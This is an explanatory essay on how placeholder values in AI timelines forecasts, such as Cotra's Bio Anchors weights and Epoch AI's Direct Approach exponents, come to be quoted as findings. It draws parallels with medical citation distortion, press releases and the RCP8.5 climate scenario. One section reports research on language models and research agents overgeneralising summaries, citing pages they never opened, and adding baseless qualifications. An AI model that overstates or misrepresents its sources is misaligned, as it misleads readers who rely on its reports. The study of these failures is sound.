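# How Placeholder Assumptions in AI Forecasting Models Come to Be Cited as Findings

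## What goes into an AI forecasting model

An AI timelines model is a calculation that estimates when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. Some forecasters ask when AI will be able to do all the coding at a leading laboratory, while others ask when "transformative AI" will arrive, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Modellers need numbers that nobody has measured, such as the computing power needed to train the system. Some of these numbers come from informed judgement. Others are placeholder assumptions, which are values or formulas that let a model run or illustrate a point but lack enough evidence to stand on their own. A finding, by contrast, rests on data or proof and could have come out otherwise. When a journalist or another modeller quotes a placeholder as if it were a finding, the number appears better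 supported than its author claimed.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces forecasts of this sort to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who compared computing power with the number of operations a human brain performs each second. Moravec wrote in 1988 that human-level AI would come in 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report (2020) instead estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a brain. AI Futures Project now extrapolates from results on a test of how long a coding task AI systems can complete.

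### Requirement, growth and date

In most of these models, the modeller estimates a requirement and how fast the world is approaching it, then calculates the year in which it will be met. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explained that Cotra's model estimates how much computation the training would take and the year in which a developer could afford that much. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, placed the date at the point where laboratories can spend as much as the training costs.

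The total work in a training run is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A FLOP count measures this total, not the machine's speed. In July 2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at approximately 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Some invented numbers show how the calculation works. Suppose that a human-level system would take 10^36 FLOP to train and that the largest run so far used 10^26. The gap is ten orders of magnitude, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten. The waiting time is then

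years = log₁₀(requirement ÷ present level) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

If training runs grow tenfold every year, they close the gap of 10 orders of magnitude in 10 years. If they grow about 3.2-fold a year, they take 20. Setting the requirement a thousand times higher would add three years to the faster forecast and six to the slower one. In this example, a thousandfold error in the requirement therefore matters less than the choice between the two growth rates, which changes the forecast by 10 years.

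Developers also learn to get more out of the same hardware, so most modellers measure effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines this as training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If better algorithms and data let a developer match an old result with a quarter of the computation, a run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 4 × 10^26. Growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, is therefore the sum of the growth in computation and the growth in efficiency.

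The same structure also works without FLOP. Eli Lifland is one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes people within about two years. In an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he said the project's timelines forecast had two main components, the trajectory of AI's time horizon and the time horizon that full automation of coding would require. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI completes at a stated success rate.

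### Four kinds of input

Inputs to AI forecasting models fall into four kinds: measured quantities, judgement estimates, placeholder assumptions and structural assumptions. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a 2023 model of when transformative AI will arrive, contains all four.

A measured quantity comes from observation. The Direct Approach team borrowed a scaling law that other researchers had fitted to real training runs. This formula relates a language model's error to its size and the amount of its training data. A simpler example is the growth of training computation, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts at 5× a year for leading language models since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. At 5× a year, the invented gap of ten orders of magnitude would close in about 14 years, or between 13 and 17 years across the interval.

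A judgement estimate is the number that an informed person considers most likely after weighing the evidence. The essay on software progress estimates that better software raises efficiency about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and adds that the answer might change "depending on the day and what I had for breakfast that morning". The estimate followed a review of published estimates and their weaknesses, with error bars that ran from about 1.1× to 300× a year. The forecast changes substantially depending on which value in the 80% interval is used. If the measured 5× is combined with a software gain of 2×, the invented gap closes in 10 years. With 10× it closes in about six, and with 50× in about four.

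One example of a placeholder assumption is an exponent in the Direct Approach. By 2023 the largest training run had reached roughly 10^25 FLOP and no transformative AI had appeared, so the Direct Approach lowers the probability that so little compute would be enough. The formula for that adjustment needs an exponent, which is set at 0.3 with the explanation that it "merely determines the smoothing of the update". The value lets the calculation run but provides no information about AI.

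A structural assumption is about the form of a model rather than the value of a number in it. In the Direct Approach, transformative AI arrives as soon as effective compute exceeds the requirement, and every date the model produces depends on that rule. Bio Anchors makes a similar assumption, that computing power is the bottleneck. Karnofsky noted that this might put the date too early, because a developer must also hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the AI a huge number of tries at the important tasks. The shape of the growth curve is also a structural assumption. Under exponential growth each doubling takes the same amount of time, while under superexponential growth each takes less time than the one before. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project compared both shapes in the 2025 model, keeping his other settings the same. With the exponential curve, the model forecast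 the full automation of coding in 2034, five years later than with the superexponential curve.

The distinctions between these kinds can be disputed, partly because a single input can belong to more than one. Epoch AI first took its rate of algorithmic progress from a poll of its own researchers. In July 2023 it switched to a rate that two researchers had estimated from historical data on computer vision. The new rate is based on data, but the model multiplies it by a factor from another internal poll to account for how much faster or slower progress might be in the systems that matter.

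A correction the team made the same month is even harder to classify, because one could fairly call it either a considered estimate or an arbitrary choice. The team believed that its method gave an upper bound on the requirement, so it pulled the whole distribution towards 10^25 FLOP, multiplying each value's distance from that point on a logarithmic scale by 5/7. An estimate of 10^32 FLOP became 10^30. The team had an argument for the direction of the correction and some argument for its size, since it thought the bound was unlikely to be too high by more than a few orders of magnitude. But that argument doesn't justify choosing 5/7 over 4/7 or 6/7, either of which would change the resulting 10^30 estimate by a factor of ten.

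Such disagreements go beyond single numbers. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland for AXRP, suggested that someone with different intuitions might fit the same past data and, with equal justification, put the decisive upturn in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland answered that this was unavoidable until forecasters could roughly agree on which trend to extrapolate and what its levels mean. His group had already written of its 2025 model that only some parameter values rest on data and that "the rest are intuitive guesses". The group defends modelling on the grounds that forecasters have to weigh these considerations anyway, and a model lets them do so openly, so that readers can change any guess they disagree with. This is a good defence of publishing the whole model, but it doesn't apply when someone quotes one of the guesses alone.

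The numbers in a forecasting model can mostly be sorted by whether different data would have changed them or someone put them in by hand. Growth of 5× a year depends on data, because slower growth in real training runs would have produced a lower figure. The exponent of 0.3 was put in by hand. Judgement estimates depend on data to varying degrees, so it helps to ask which observations would have changed them and by how much.

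How precise a number looks is a poor guide to how much evidence supports it. The Direct Approach includes a "slowdown factor", which stands for how much more text a human judge needs than an ideal statistical reasoner to tell machine writing from human writing. Its median, 53.1, came from an internal poll. The authors had no reliable data on human judges and called the factor "perhaps the most subjective" of their parameters. The same model prices a top AI chip at a round $5,000, but the team chose that price to make computation per dollar match what buyers were getting in 2023, so different market data would have required a different price.

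### Ranges and repeated runs

The worked example used point values, or one number for each input. Modellers who are unsure of an input usually give it a distribution, which spreads probability over a range, and then run a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, a computer draws a random value for every input from its distribution and calculates the date. It repeats this many times. If the invented gap ranges from 8 to 12 orders of magnitude and yearly progress from 0.5 to 1, every run will give a result between 8 and 24 years. One run might draw 9 and 0.9, which gives 10 years, and the next might draw 11 and 0.55, which gives 20.

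In the Direct Approach, a run counts as a success in year *t* if

A × I × F > T

where A is the efficiency gain from better algorithms by that year, I is the money available for one training run, F is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and T is the requirement. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of runs that meet the condition. After several revisions, Epoch AI's default settings gave 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median date of 2029.

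Running the model more times smooths the curve but adds no evidence. If the range for an input came from a poll, the respondents' errors carry over into the spread of dates. Every run also assumes that enough computation brings transformative AI, so the spread leaves out the chance that this assumption is false.

### Model output and the forecaster's own view

An all-things-considered forecast is what a forecaster believes after adjusting a model's output for whatever the model leaves out. Epoch AI warned readers not to treat the Direct Approach's output as its authors' all-things-considered views. With Lifland's own settings, the 2025 model gave a median of late 2030, but his all-things-considered median was mid-2032, mainly because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found and because it did not treat a shortage of training data as a separate obstacle. He had similarly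 adjusted the AI 2027 model's forecast from December 2028 to 2030, and later judged that the adjusted date looked more accurate.

A model's output can also differ widely from the direct forecasts of the people who supplied some of its inputs. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) and 89 experts of various kinds. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar put the participants' answers about algorithmic progress and spending into an early version of Epoch AI's model and left most other inputs as they were. With the superforecasters' numbers, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly in a survey after the tournament. With the experts' numbers, the model gave 65%, while the experts' direct answer was 16%.

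Differing definitions may explain part of the gap. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, whereas the model counts it as arriving once a developer could afford the training. The superforecasters may also have rejected the model's rule that enough computation is sufficient, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations. Their inputs could also have made the model's dates too late. Their answers implied that spending on the largest training runs would grow by an average of 6% to 11% a year between 2024 and 2050, but Epoch AI now finds training costs rising 3.5-fold a year, which would have brought the dates much closer. Hadshar cautioned that the model's results did not represent what the participants believed. Attributing the model's 53% chance to the superforecasters would credit them with Epoch AI's rule and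 most of Epoch AI's inputs, and with about fourteen times the probability they gave when asked.

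## How citation turns an assumption into a fact

An assumption usually becomes an accepted fact in several steps, although a single careless sentence can also misattribute a model's output. Suppose a modeller writes, "we set the requirement at 10^36 FLOP to illustrate the method". A second writer leaves out the caveat and reports that training will take about 10^36 FLOP. A third cites the second writer instead of the modeller, and so never sees the words "to illustrate". Others repeat the figure, and a newcomer who has seen it in ten places mistakes them for ten independent pieces of evidence.

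Citations multiply quickly as papers repeat a figure. If ten papers give the figure and each cites all the earlier ones, there are 45 citations among them and 511 different chains of citations back to the first paper, which has no evidence for the figure.

### One medical claim in 242 papers

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Greenberg (2009) traced chains like these for a claim about a muscle disease, sporadic inclusion body myositis. Many specialists believed that β amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in these patients' muscle fibres and injures them. Greenberg collected every statement about this belief from the English-language papers in PubMed, a database of medical research, up to October 2007. He recorded which papers each statement cited in support, but did no experiments to test the belief itself. A colleague checked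 the extraction for 17% of the papers.

Greenberg's network contained 242 papers and 675 citations. He classed each citation as supportive, neutral or critical, then counted the chains they formed. Of 220,609 chains, 220,553 supported the claim. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold and the number of supportive chains grew 777-fold. The number of critical citations rose to only 21, and the number of critical chains to only 28.

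There was much less data than these totals suggest. Four papers had experimental data supporting the claim, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined a combined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them and five or fewer in the other seven. A typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres.

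Greenberg sorted the distortions he found into citation bias, amplification and invention. Citation bias is the systematic neglect of papers whose content conflicts with a claim. Of the 214 citations to these ten papers, 94% went to the four supportive papers and 6% to the six critical ones. Two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones, so dislike of a rival laboratory doesn't explain the bias. One of those two was never cited again by the laboratory's researchers, though they made 104 citations about β amyloid to other papers with data.

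To see how much the neglect mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical evidence available at the time. He then reran his algorithm for identifying the most authoritative papers, which ranks papers much as a search engine ranks web pages. Five of the six neglected papers now counted as authorities.

Amplification is the growth of a belief through citations to papers that contain no data on it. One review article was on 63% of the citation chains, and four reviews by a single research group were on 95%. Four papers picked at random would have been on about 8%. Writers can have good reasons to cite a review. Greenberg counted the citation as amplification only when a writer used the review to support experimental results that someone else had reported.

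Invention is Greenberg's term for several ways of creating a fact by citation. In citation diversion, a writer cites a work but changes its meaning. One of the critical papers reported no β amyloid or precursor protein in three of five patients and found it in only a "few fibres" in the other two, yet three later papers cited that paper as confirmation. Over the next ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive chains. A dead end citation points to a paper that does not address the claim. In back door invention, writers repeatedly present abstracts as if they were peer-reviewed papers. In title invention, a paper's title reports experimental results that the paper does not contain.

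Citation transmutation, the conversion of a hypothesis into a fact through citation alone, is the form of invention that most resembles what happens to a placeholder. Greenberg's example was the idea that β amyloid accumulates before other abnormalities appear in the muscle. He found it stated as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact in 27 papers, with 37 supporting citations, nine of which were dead ends. One paper stated as fact that the deposits come before the fibres develop vacuoles (small cavities), but cited an earlier paper that had proposed only that they "may represent early changes".

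The distortions also appeared in grant proposals. Greenberg requested 27 that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and the agency released nine, eight of which contained citation bias or invention. In one, the applicants justified their focus on β amyloid by calling its accumulation an early event, although the two papers they cited described this only as a hypothesis or a likelihood.

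Greenberg thought the belief might be an information cascade, in which people see more advantage in accepting the prevailing view than in acting on what they know themselves. He also acknowledged that many authors may not have known about the critical data, which no review article mentioned. He categorised the statements by his own reading of them, and another reader might classify some differently. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a review by critics of an operation that removes secondary tumours from the lung, describes a similar network of 72 studies on a different disease. An article questioning whether the operation works received only two citations in that network.

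A medical writer can avoid amplification by citing the experiments, but a placeholder in an AI forecast has no experiments behind it. Citing the original model therefore adds no data, though it lets readers see that the modeller called the number an illustration. Neither Greenberg nor the lung researchers collected data on the AI literature, so the argument that AI forecasts go through the same steps rests on individual cases in which someone has traced a number from the citing sentence back to the model.

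### How often writers misreport their sources

Greenberg chose a claim that he had reason to examine, so we can't use his results to estimate how common such errors are. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) estimates their frequency by pooling 46 studies in which researchers checked a total of 32,074 quotations against their sources. In this literature, a quotation is any claim that an author attributes to a source, even if it is paraphrased.

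Baethge and Jergas estimated that 16.9% of quotations were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 14.1% to 20.0%. In 8.0% of quotations the error was major, which usually means that the source did not support the claim at all. Another 7.8% contained a minor error, such as "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Secondary citations, in which an author cites a work that merely repeats the claim, made up 5.3%. These figures come from different subsets of the studies, so they don't sum to the total. The error rate did not improve between the earliest quotations, from 1984, and the latest, from 2022.

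The individual studies disagreed widely. The reviewers calculated that another study of the same kind could plausibly find a total error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. For 22 of the studies, they had to estimate how many quotations had been checked. Those studies had an average error rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% in the rest, so the pooled figure may be too low. In an earlier review of 15 studies, *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, Mogull (2017) estimated the rate of content errors at 14.5% and counted secondary citations separately, at 10.4%.

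These figures all come from medicine, mostly from peer-reviewed research articles. Brewin (2023), in *Inaccuracy in the Scientific Record and Open Postpublication Critique*, noted that comparable analyses are rare even in psychology. AI forecasts circulate largely through reports, blog posts and interviews, where the rate could be higher or lower.

These studies are also poorly suited to catching a misused placeholder. An author who copies a model's exponent correctly and cites the right report has made no obvious error. Mogull classed it as a minor error when a writer draws a conclusion that the source's authors were unwilling to draw, but this is the main mistake a writer can make with a placeholder.

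Small error rates matter more when a claim is repeated from writer to writer. If each writer in a chain of five had an 8% chance of seriously misreporting the one before, and nobody checked the original, the claim would have about a one in three chance of being seriously distorted by the end. This assumes the errors are independent, which they probably aren't. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) used an automated measure to compare 13 million pairs of citing and cited sentences, and found a "telephone effect". When one paper reported an original claim unfaithfully, later papers that cited both that paper and the original strayed even further from the original.

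Listing an original source as a reference is weak evidence that the author relied on it, because some authors learn about a source from an intermediary and then cite only the original. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* sets out to detect this practice. Counts of secondary citations miss these cases because the reference looks correct, and readers are unlikely to notice them either. *Significance and implications of accurate and proper citations in clinical research studies* (Ngatuvai, Autrey and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey by Aksnes and Rip in which only 4% of published scientists regularly checked the citations in articles they read.

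### Press releases and news

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) checked whether exaggeration in health news starts with journalists or earlier, in university press releases. They compared each of 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading UK universities in 2011, with the journal article and any news coverage, 668 stories in all. They counted a press release or story as exaggerated if it went beyond the journal article in its advice, the strength of its causal claims, or its inferences about humans from studies of animals or cells. They rated causal claims on a scale that ran from wording such as "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" up to "drinking wine increases cancer risk".

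| Exaggerated element | Share of press releases | Share of news stories when the release exaggerated | Share of news stories when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Inference to humans from animal or cell studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

News stories were far more likely to exaggerate when the press release already had. The study was observational, so something in the journal articles might have led both press officers and journalists to the same overstatement. Sumner and colleagues also checked only whether a claim went beyond the article, not whether the stronger claim was scientifically justified. But universities usually get the scientists' approval before issuing a press release, so the people who wrote the original hedge often had a chance to put it back. A modelling group that writes its own summary or announcement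 has a similar chance to keep its hedges.

Exaggeration did not clearly bring more coverage. Of the press releases with exaggerated advice, 59% received at least one news story, compared with 52% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Caveats were rare, and the researchers found no sign that they discouraged journalists from covering a study. Others have since tested this in trials.

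Some press offices may have responded to the criticism. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* found that the share of press releases that overstated causal claims fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after Sumner and colleagues published their results. But the confidence intervals for the two years overlap, and the accompanying fall in overstated claims in the news was not statistically significant.

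### Summaries by language models

Language models now write many of the summaries through which people learn about research. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries that ten models produced from 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. It looked for summaries that broadened a conclusion by turning a finding about particular participants into a general statement, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a description into a recommendation. In one case, researchers had reported that two weekly doses of a diabetes drug worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary from Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group.

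Three of the newer models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. Telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary. But summaries by Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals in how broad their conclusions were.

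These models date from 2023 to early 2025, and their successors behave differently in some respects. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven systems that search for sources and write long reports with citations. They call it "smoothing" when a report draws a firmer or broader conclusion than its cited documents support. To measure it, they had one agent search the cited documents for evidence for each conclusion and another search for evidence that qualified or contradicted it. An automated judge then scored the conclusion from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as material smoothing.

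For every system and every set of questions, at least 22% of conclusions scored 3 or more. The share was about a quarter for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 85% to 93% for Google's Gemini Deep Research. It was 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the good result that Peters and Chin-Yee found for earlier Claude models on single papers does not carry over to reports that combine many. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, opened only 19% of the pages it cited. Human authors have long cited sources they have not read, but software can do so on a much larger scale.

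Machine learning papers have also become less hedged. *SciZoom* (2026), which compares papers from before and after the spread of language models, found that words such as "may", "might" and "suggest" became 22.8% less frequent in abstracts, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" held steady. *SciZoom* describes this as consistent with language models removing cautious wording from drafts, but a comparison of two periods can't rule out other causes.

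Under some instructions, the newest models err in the opposite direction. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked them to revise each one to withstand peer review. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra added qualifications that had no basis in the text it was given. In paragraphs analysing results, it averaged 1.30 of these per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals. It also retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims, while no other model retracted more than 1%. Checks against the full papers showed that most retractions corrected real overstatements, but most added qualifications were redundant. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, the extra qualifications disappeared.

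The amount of hedging in a machine-written text therefore depends partly on what the user asked for. The language model may have dropped a caveat that was in the source or added one that wasn't, so readers have to check the source to learn how its author described the number.

### A climate scenario as "business as usual"

In climate research, many writers changed how they described a scenario whose numbers stayed the same. Climate models need a path of future emissions to run. In 2011 researchers developed four hypothetical paths for modelling experiments, and the most extreme was RCP8.5. According to Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario*, they meant it to represent a "very high baseline emission scenario", with warming of nearly 5°C above preindustrial temperatures. A baseline here is a world without new climate policy, and many baselines are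 possible.

Scientists and journalists nevertheless widely described RCP8.5 as "business as usual" (Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, 2021). In *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, Hausfather (2019) pointed out that the phrase suggests a likely outcome if society makes no concerted effort to cut emissions. By then several researchers had criticised the scenario's assumptions, including a dramatic expansion in coal use. In *Emissions*, a comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) urged their colleagues to stop treating the worst case as the most likely one.

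Calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" had some basis, because it was a baseline, though a high one. The climate scientist Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, argued that the *Nature* comment was itself misleading. He objected that Hausfather had put warming under business as usual at only about 3°C, when people typically cited a range of 3°C to 5°C from past projections. Gavin (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, a post on the climate science blog RealClimate, was content to drop the phrase but thought the change "not very substantive" compared with the larger questions. According to IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer on the scenarios published in 2026, the new highest emissions path is below the old one, but warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 because the climate's response is uncertain.

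The choice of baseline also changes how much progress the world appears to have made. Policy and technology have reduced the warming expected by 2100 by about 1.7°C relative to RCP8.5. Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* argues that the average of the published baselines, about 3.5°C, is easier to justify as an estimate of warming without that progress. Relative to that average, the reduction is about 0.7°C. The mislabelled scenario could therefore exaggerate both future warming and past progress.

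In 2026 the scientists who developed the new scenarios wrote that the emissions in RCP8.5 "have become implausible". President Donald Trump responded that the United Nations' climate committee had "admitted that its own projections (RCP8.5) were WRONG". RCP8.5's developers had never offered it as a forecast, but Trump treated it as one that had failed.

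## Compute requirements and algorithmic progress in the Bio Anchors model

Ajeya Cotra wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), known as Bio Anchors, while working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether transformative AI could plausibly arrive within 10 to 20 years. If so, it would spend more on the subject and could aim its grants at particular institutions and methods. Bio Anchors estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020, based on comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up.

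Cotra published the report as a draft. In the note announcing it, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she said that she had worked mostly on the structure of the model, that the estimates were "very much in flux", and that many inputs "aren't pinned down well". She also asked people not to share the report widely "in a low-bandwidth way", for instance by posting its main graphics on Facebook or Twitter, because it might contain errors and did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

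### The estimate of the brain's computing power

All six of Cotra's comparisons depend on how much computation a brain performs, which she put at about 10^15 FLOP per second for a human. She took this figure from her colleague Joseph Carlsmith. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he approached the question through the brain's biology. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, he consulted more than 30 experts, considered four estimation methods and thought it "more likely than not" that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough.

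One method, which Cotra outlined in a 2021 interview with Filan for AXRP, counts events at synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. A synapse fires about once a second, and each firing counts as 1 to 10 FLOP. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the brain would perform between 10^14 and 10^16 FLOP per second. This leaves out whatever happens inside neurons. But synapses outnumber neurons by about a thousand to one, so the work inside a neuron would have to require more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse to dominate the total. People who reject the estimate usually argue that the brain is too mysterious to rule that out. Carlsmith examined many possible sources of extra computation and found most of them implausible.

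Carlsmith's own range for this method was wider, from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. His 10^15 is a judgement about how much would be enough with the right software, so quoting it as a measurement of the brain's speed would be wrong.

An error in this figure produces a larger error in the training requirement. For the anchors that Cotra weighted most heavily, a model that performs more computation per second also has more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and needs more training data. Cotra calculated that raising computation per second by one order of magnitude raises the training requirement by about two, so the four orders of magnitude in Carlsmith's range become about eight.

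### Six anchors

Four of the six anchors use the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the number of FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", which is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. P is the number of parameters. The number of training data points is K × P^α, where K and α describe how it grows with the size of the model. H, the effective horizon length, is how long the model must act before it receives feedback on whether it did well.

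Cotra set F at about 10^16, ten times the brain figure. A transformative model might need somewhat less power than a brain, but human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, and she thought this inefficiency would have the larger effect. She set P at about 3 × 10^14 by dividing F by 30, a ratio she based roughly on existing neural networks and applied "for simplicity" to the whole distribution.

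H was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while a model that plays StarCraft may get none until the game ends ten minutes later. An animal may live for years before it reproduces or fails to. Cotra considered values from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, and divided the range "somewhat arbitrarily" into short, medium and long horizons. If H is one year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, and the model needs roughly one data point per parameter, the formula gives about 10^38 FLOP.

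| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, with an upward adjustment | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Feedback within 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
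| Long-horizon neural network | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of the above | More computation than any anchor predicts | No estimate | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain performs in 32 years. At 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds, the total is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand. She had reasons to adjust upwards, among them that GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading, but she chose the size of the adjustment "somewhat arbitrarily". A further correction, for amounts of computation that companies could already afford, brought the median to 10^28 FLOP, ten thousand times the biological figure.

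Cotra spent less time on the evolution anchor than on any of her other hypotheses. She assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time and that the average one had the brain of a nematode worm, which performs about 10^4 FLOP per second. Over 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^41 FLOP. She believed researchers could improve on evolution, for example by using smaller populations and clearer tests of fitness, which would justify a lower figure. In what she called "an easy fudge", she left the figure unchanged, partly because she had also omitted things that would raise it.

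The genome anchor uses the best-measured number in the set, the roughly 750 million bytes of information in human DNA. The anchor was still unconvincing because it requires a model with over a million times fewer parameters than an ordinary neural network of the same power, and Cotra doubted that researchers could design one quickly.

### Combining the anchors

Each anchor is a probability distribution over FLOP, and the table gives only the medians. Before combining the distributions, Cotra removed probability from the low end. AlphaStar, a system that plays StarCraft, had used about 10^23 FLOP in 2019. She reasoned that if so little compute were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. She ruled out everything below 10^23 FLOP, left the probabilities above 10^27 unchanged, and reduced those in between on a sliding scale. This removed about 30% of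 the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one.

Cotra then chose the weights, starting with the anchor requiring the most compute and working down. She thought there was a 90% chance that the evolution anchor or one requiring less compute would work, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor or one requiring less would. After she assigned probabilities to the four anchors requiring the least compute, 15% remained for the long-horizon anchor and 10% for the evolution anchor. She wrote that someone could defend 25% instead of 10% for "none of the above", and she could also see how someone might put the 80% figure closer to a third.

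The combined distribution is the weighted sum

p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + … + w₇p₇(x)

where each p is one anchor's distribution and each w its weight. The three cheapest anchors have a combined weight of 35%, and half of the medium-horizon weight brings the total to 50%. If the distributions did not overlap, the overall median would therefore be the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34. They do overlap, so this is only approximate. As Cotra told Filan, the full distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

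The seventh distribution, for "none of the above", is purely a placeholder. Cotra could not estimate how much computation would be needed if every anchor were too low, so she drew what she called an arbitrary "dummy distribution" to the right of the others. She explained that its location was "completely irrelevant" and that she included it only so that her plotting software would draw the rest at the right height. When calculating dates, she assumed that if every anchor were too low, transformative AI would not arrive this century. Someone who saw the chart without the text could easily mistake the extra hump for an estimate, which is a good reason to ask people not to post the graphics alone.

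Cotra called the weights the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise" when she spoke to Filan. As a check, she had given every anchor the same weight, and the median barely moved. But the probability of transformative AI within 5 or 10 years, the dates that mattered most to Open Philanthropy, changed considerably. The median was stable mainly because the low-compute and high-compute anchors lie on either side of it.

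### How later writers reported the model

Of five texts that describe or use Bio Anchors, four kept its main caveats, but two of those four got some of the numbers wrong.

Epoch AI's illustrated summary from 2022 described the report as a draft, listed its main sources of uncertainty and advised caution about its forecasts. But it swapped two of Cotra's weights, giving the short-horizon anchor 15% and the long-horizon anchor 20%. The three neural-network weights still add up to 65%, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake. The summary also put the short-horizon median at 10^32 FLOP and the long-horizon median at 10^37 FLOP, each a factor of ten from Cotra's. It correctly started the long-horizon range at 10^6 seconds, whereas Cotra's text starts it at 8.8 hours, which is incompatible with her stated median of one year.

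In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put numbers from the 2022 forecasting tournament into Cotra's model. She quoted Cotra's report with page numbers, restated which inputs Cotra considered weak, and warned that the results did not represent the forecasters' overall views. Karnofsky, in his summary for lay readers, called Bio Anchors the most informative forecast of transformative AI he knew of, "with some caveats".

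Six years later, the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the model's record in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He reproduced Cotra's section on algorithmic progress at length, including her warnings, but he put the evolution anchor at 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times her figure, and described five anchors instead of six. He also conflated two meanings of "horizon" when he considered the shortest horizon "ruled out" because AI systems can now complete tasks that take people hours. Cotra's horizon is the time before a model gets feedback in training, while the newer time horizon is the length of task it can complete. Cotra had allowed for skills learned with quick feedback to carry over to longer tasks, so a system trained mostly to predict the next word that then completes a day's work would support the short-horizon anchor.

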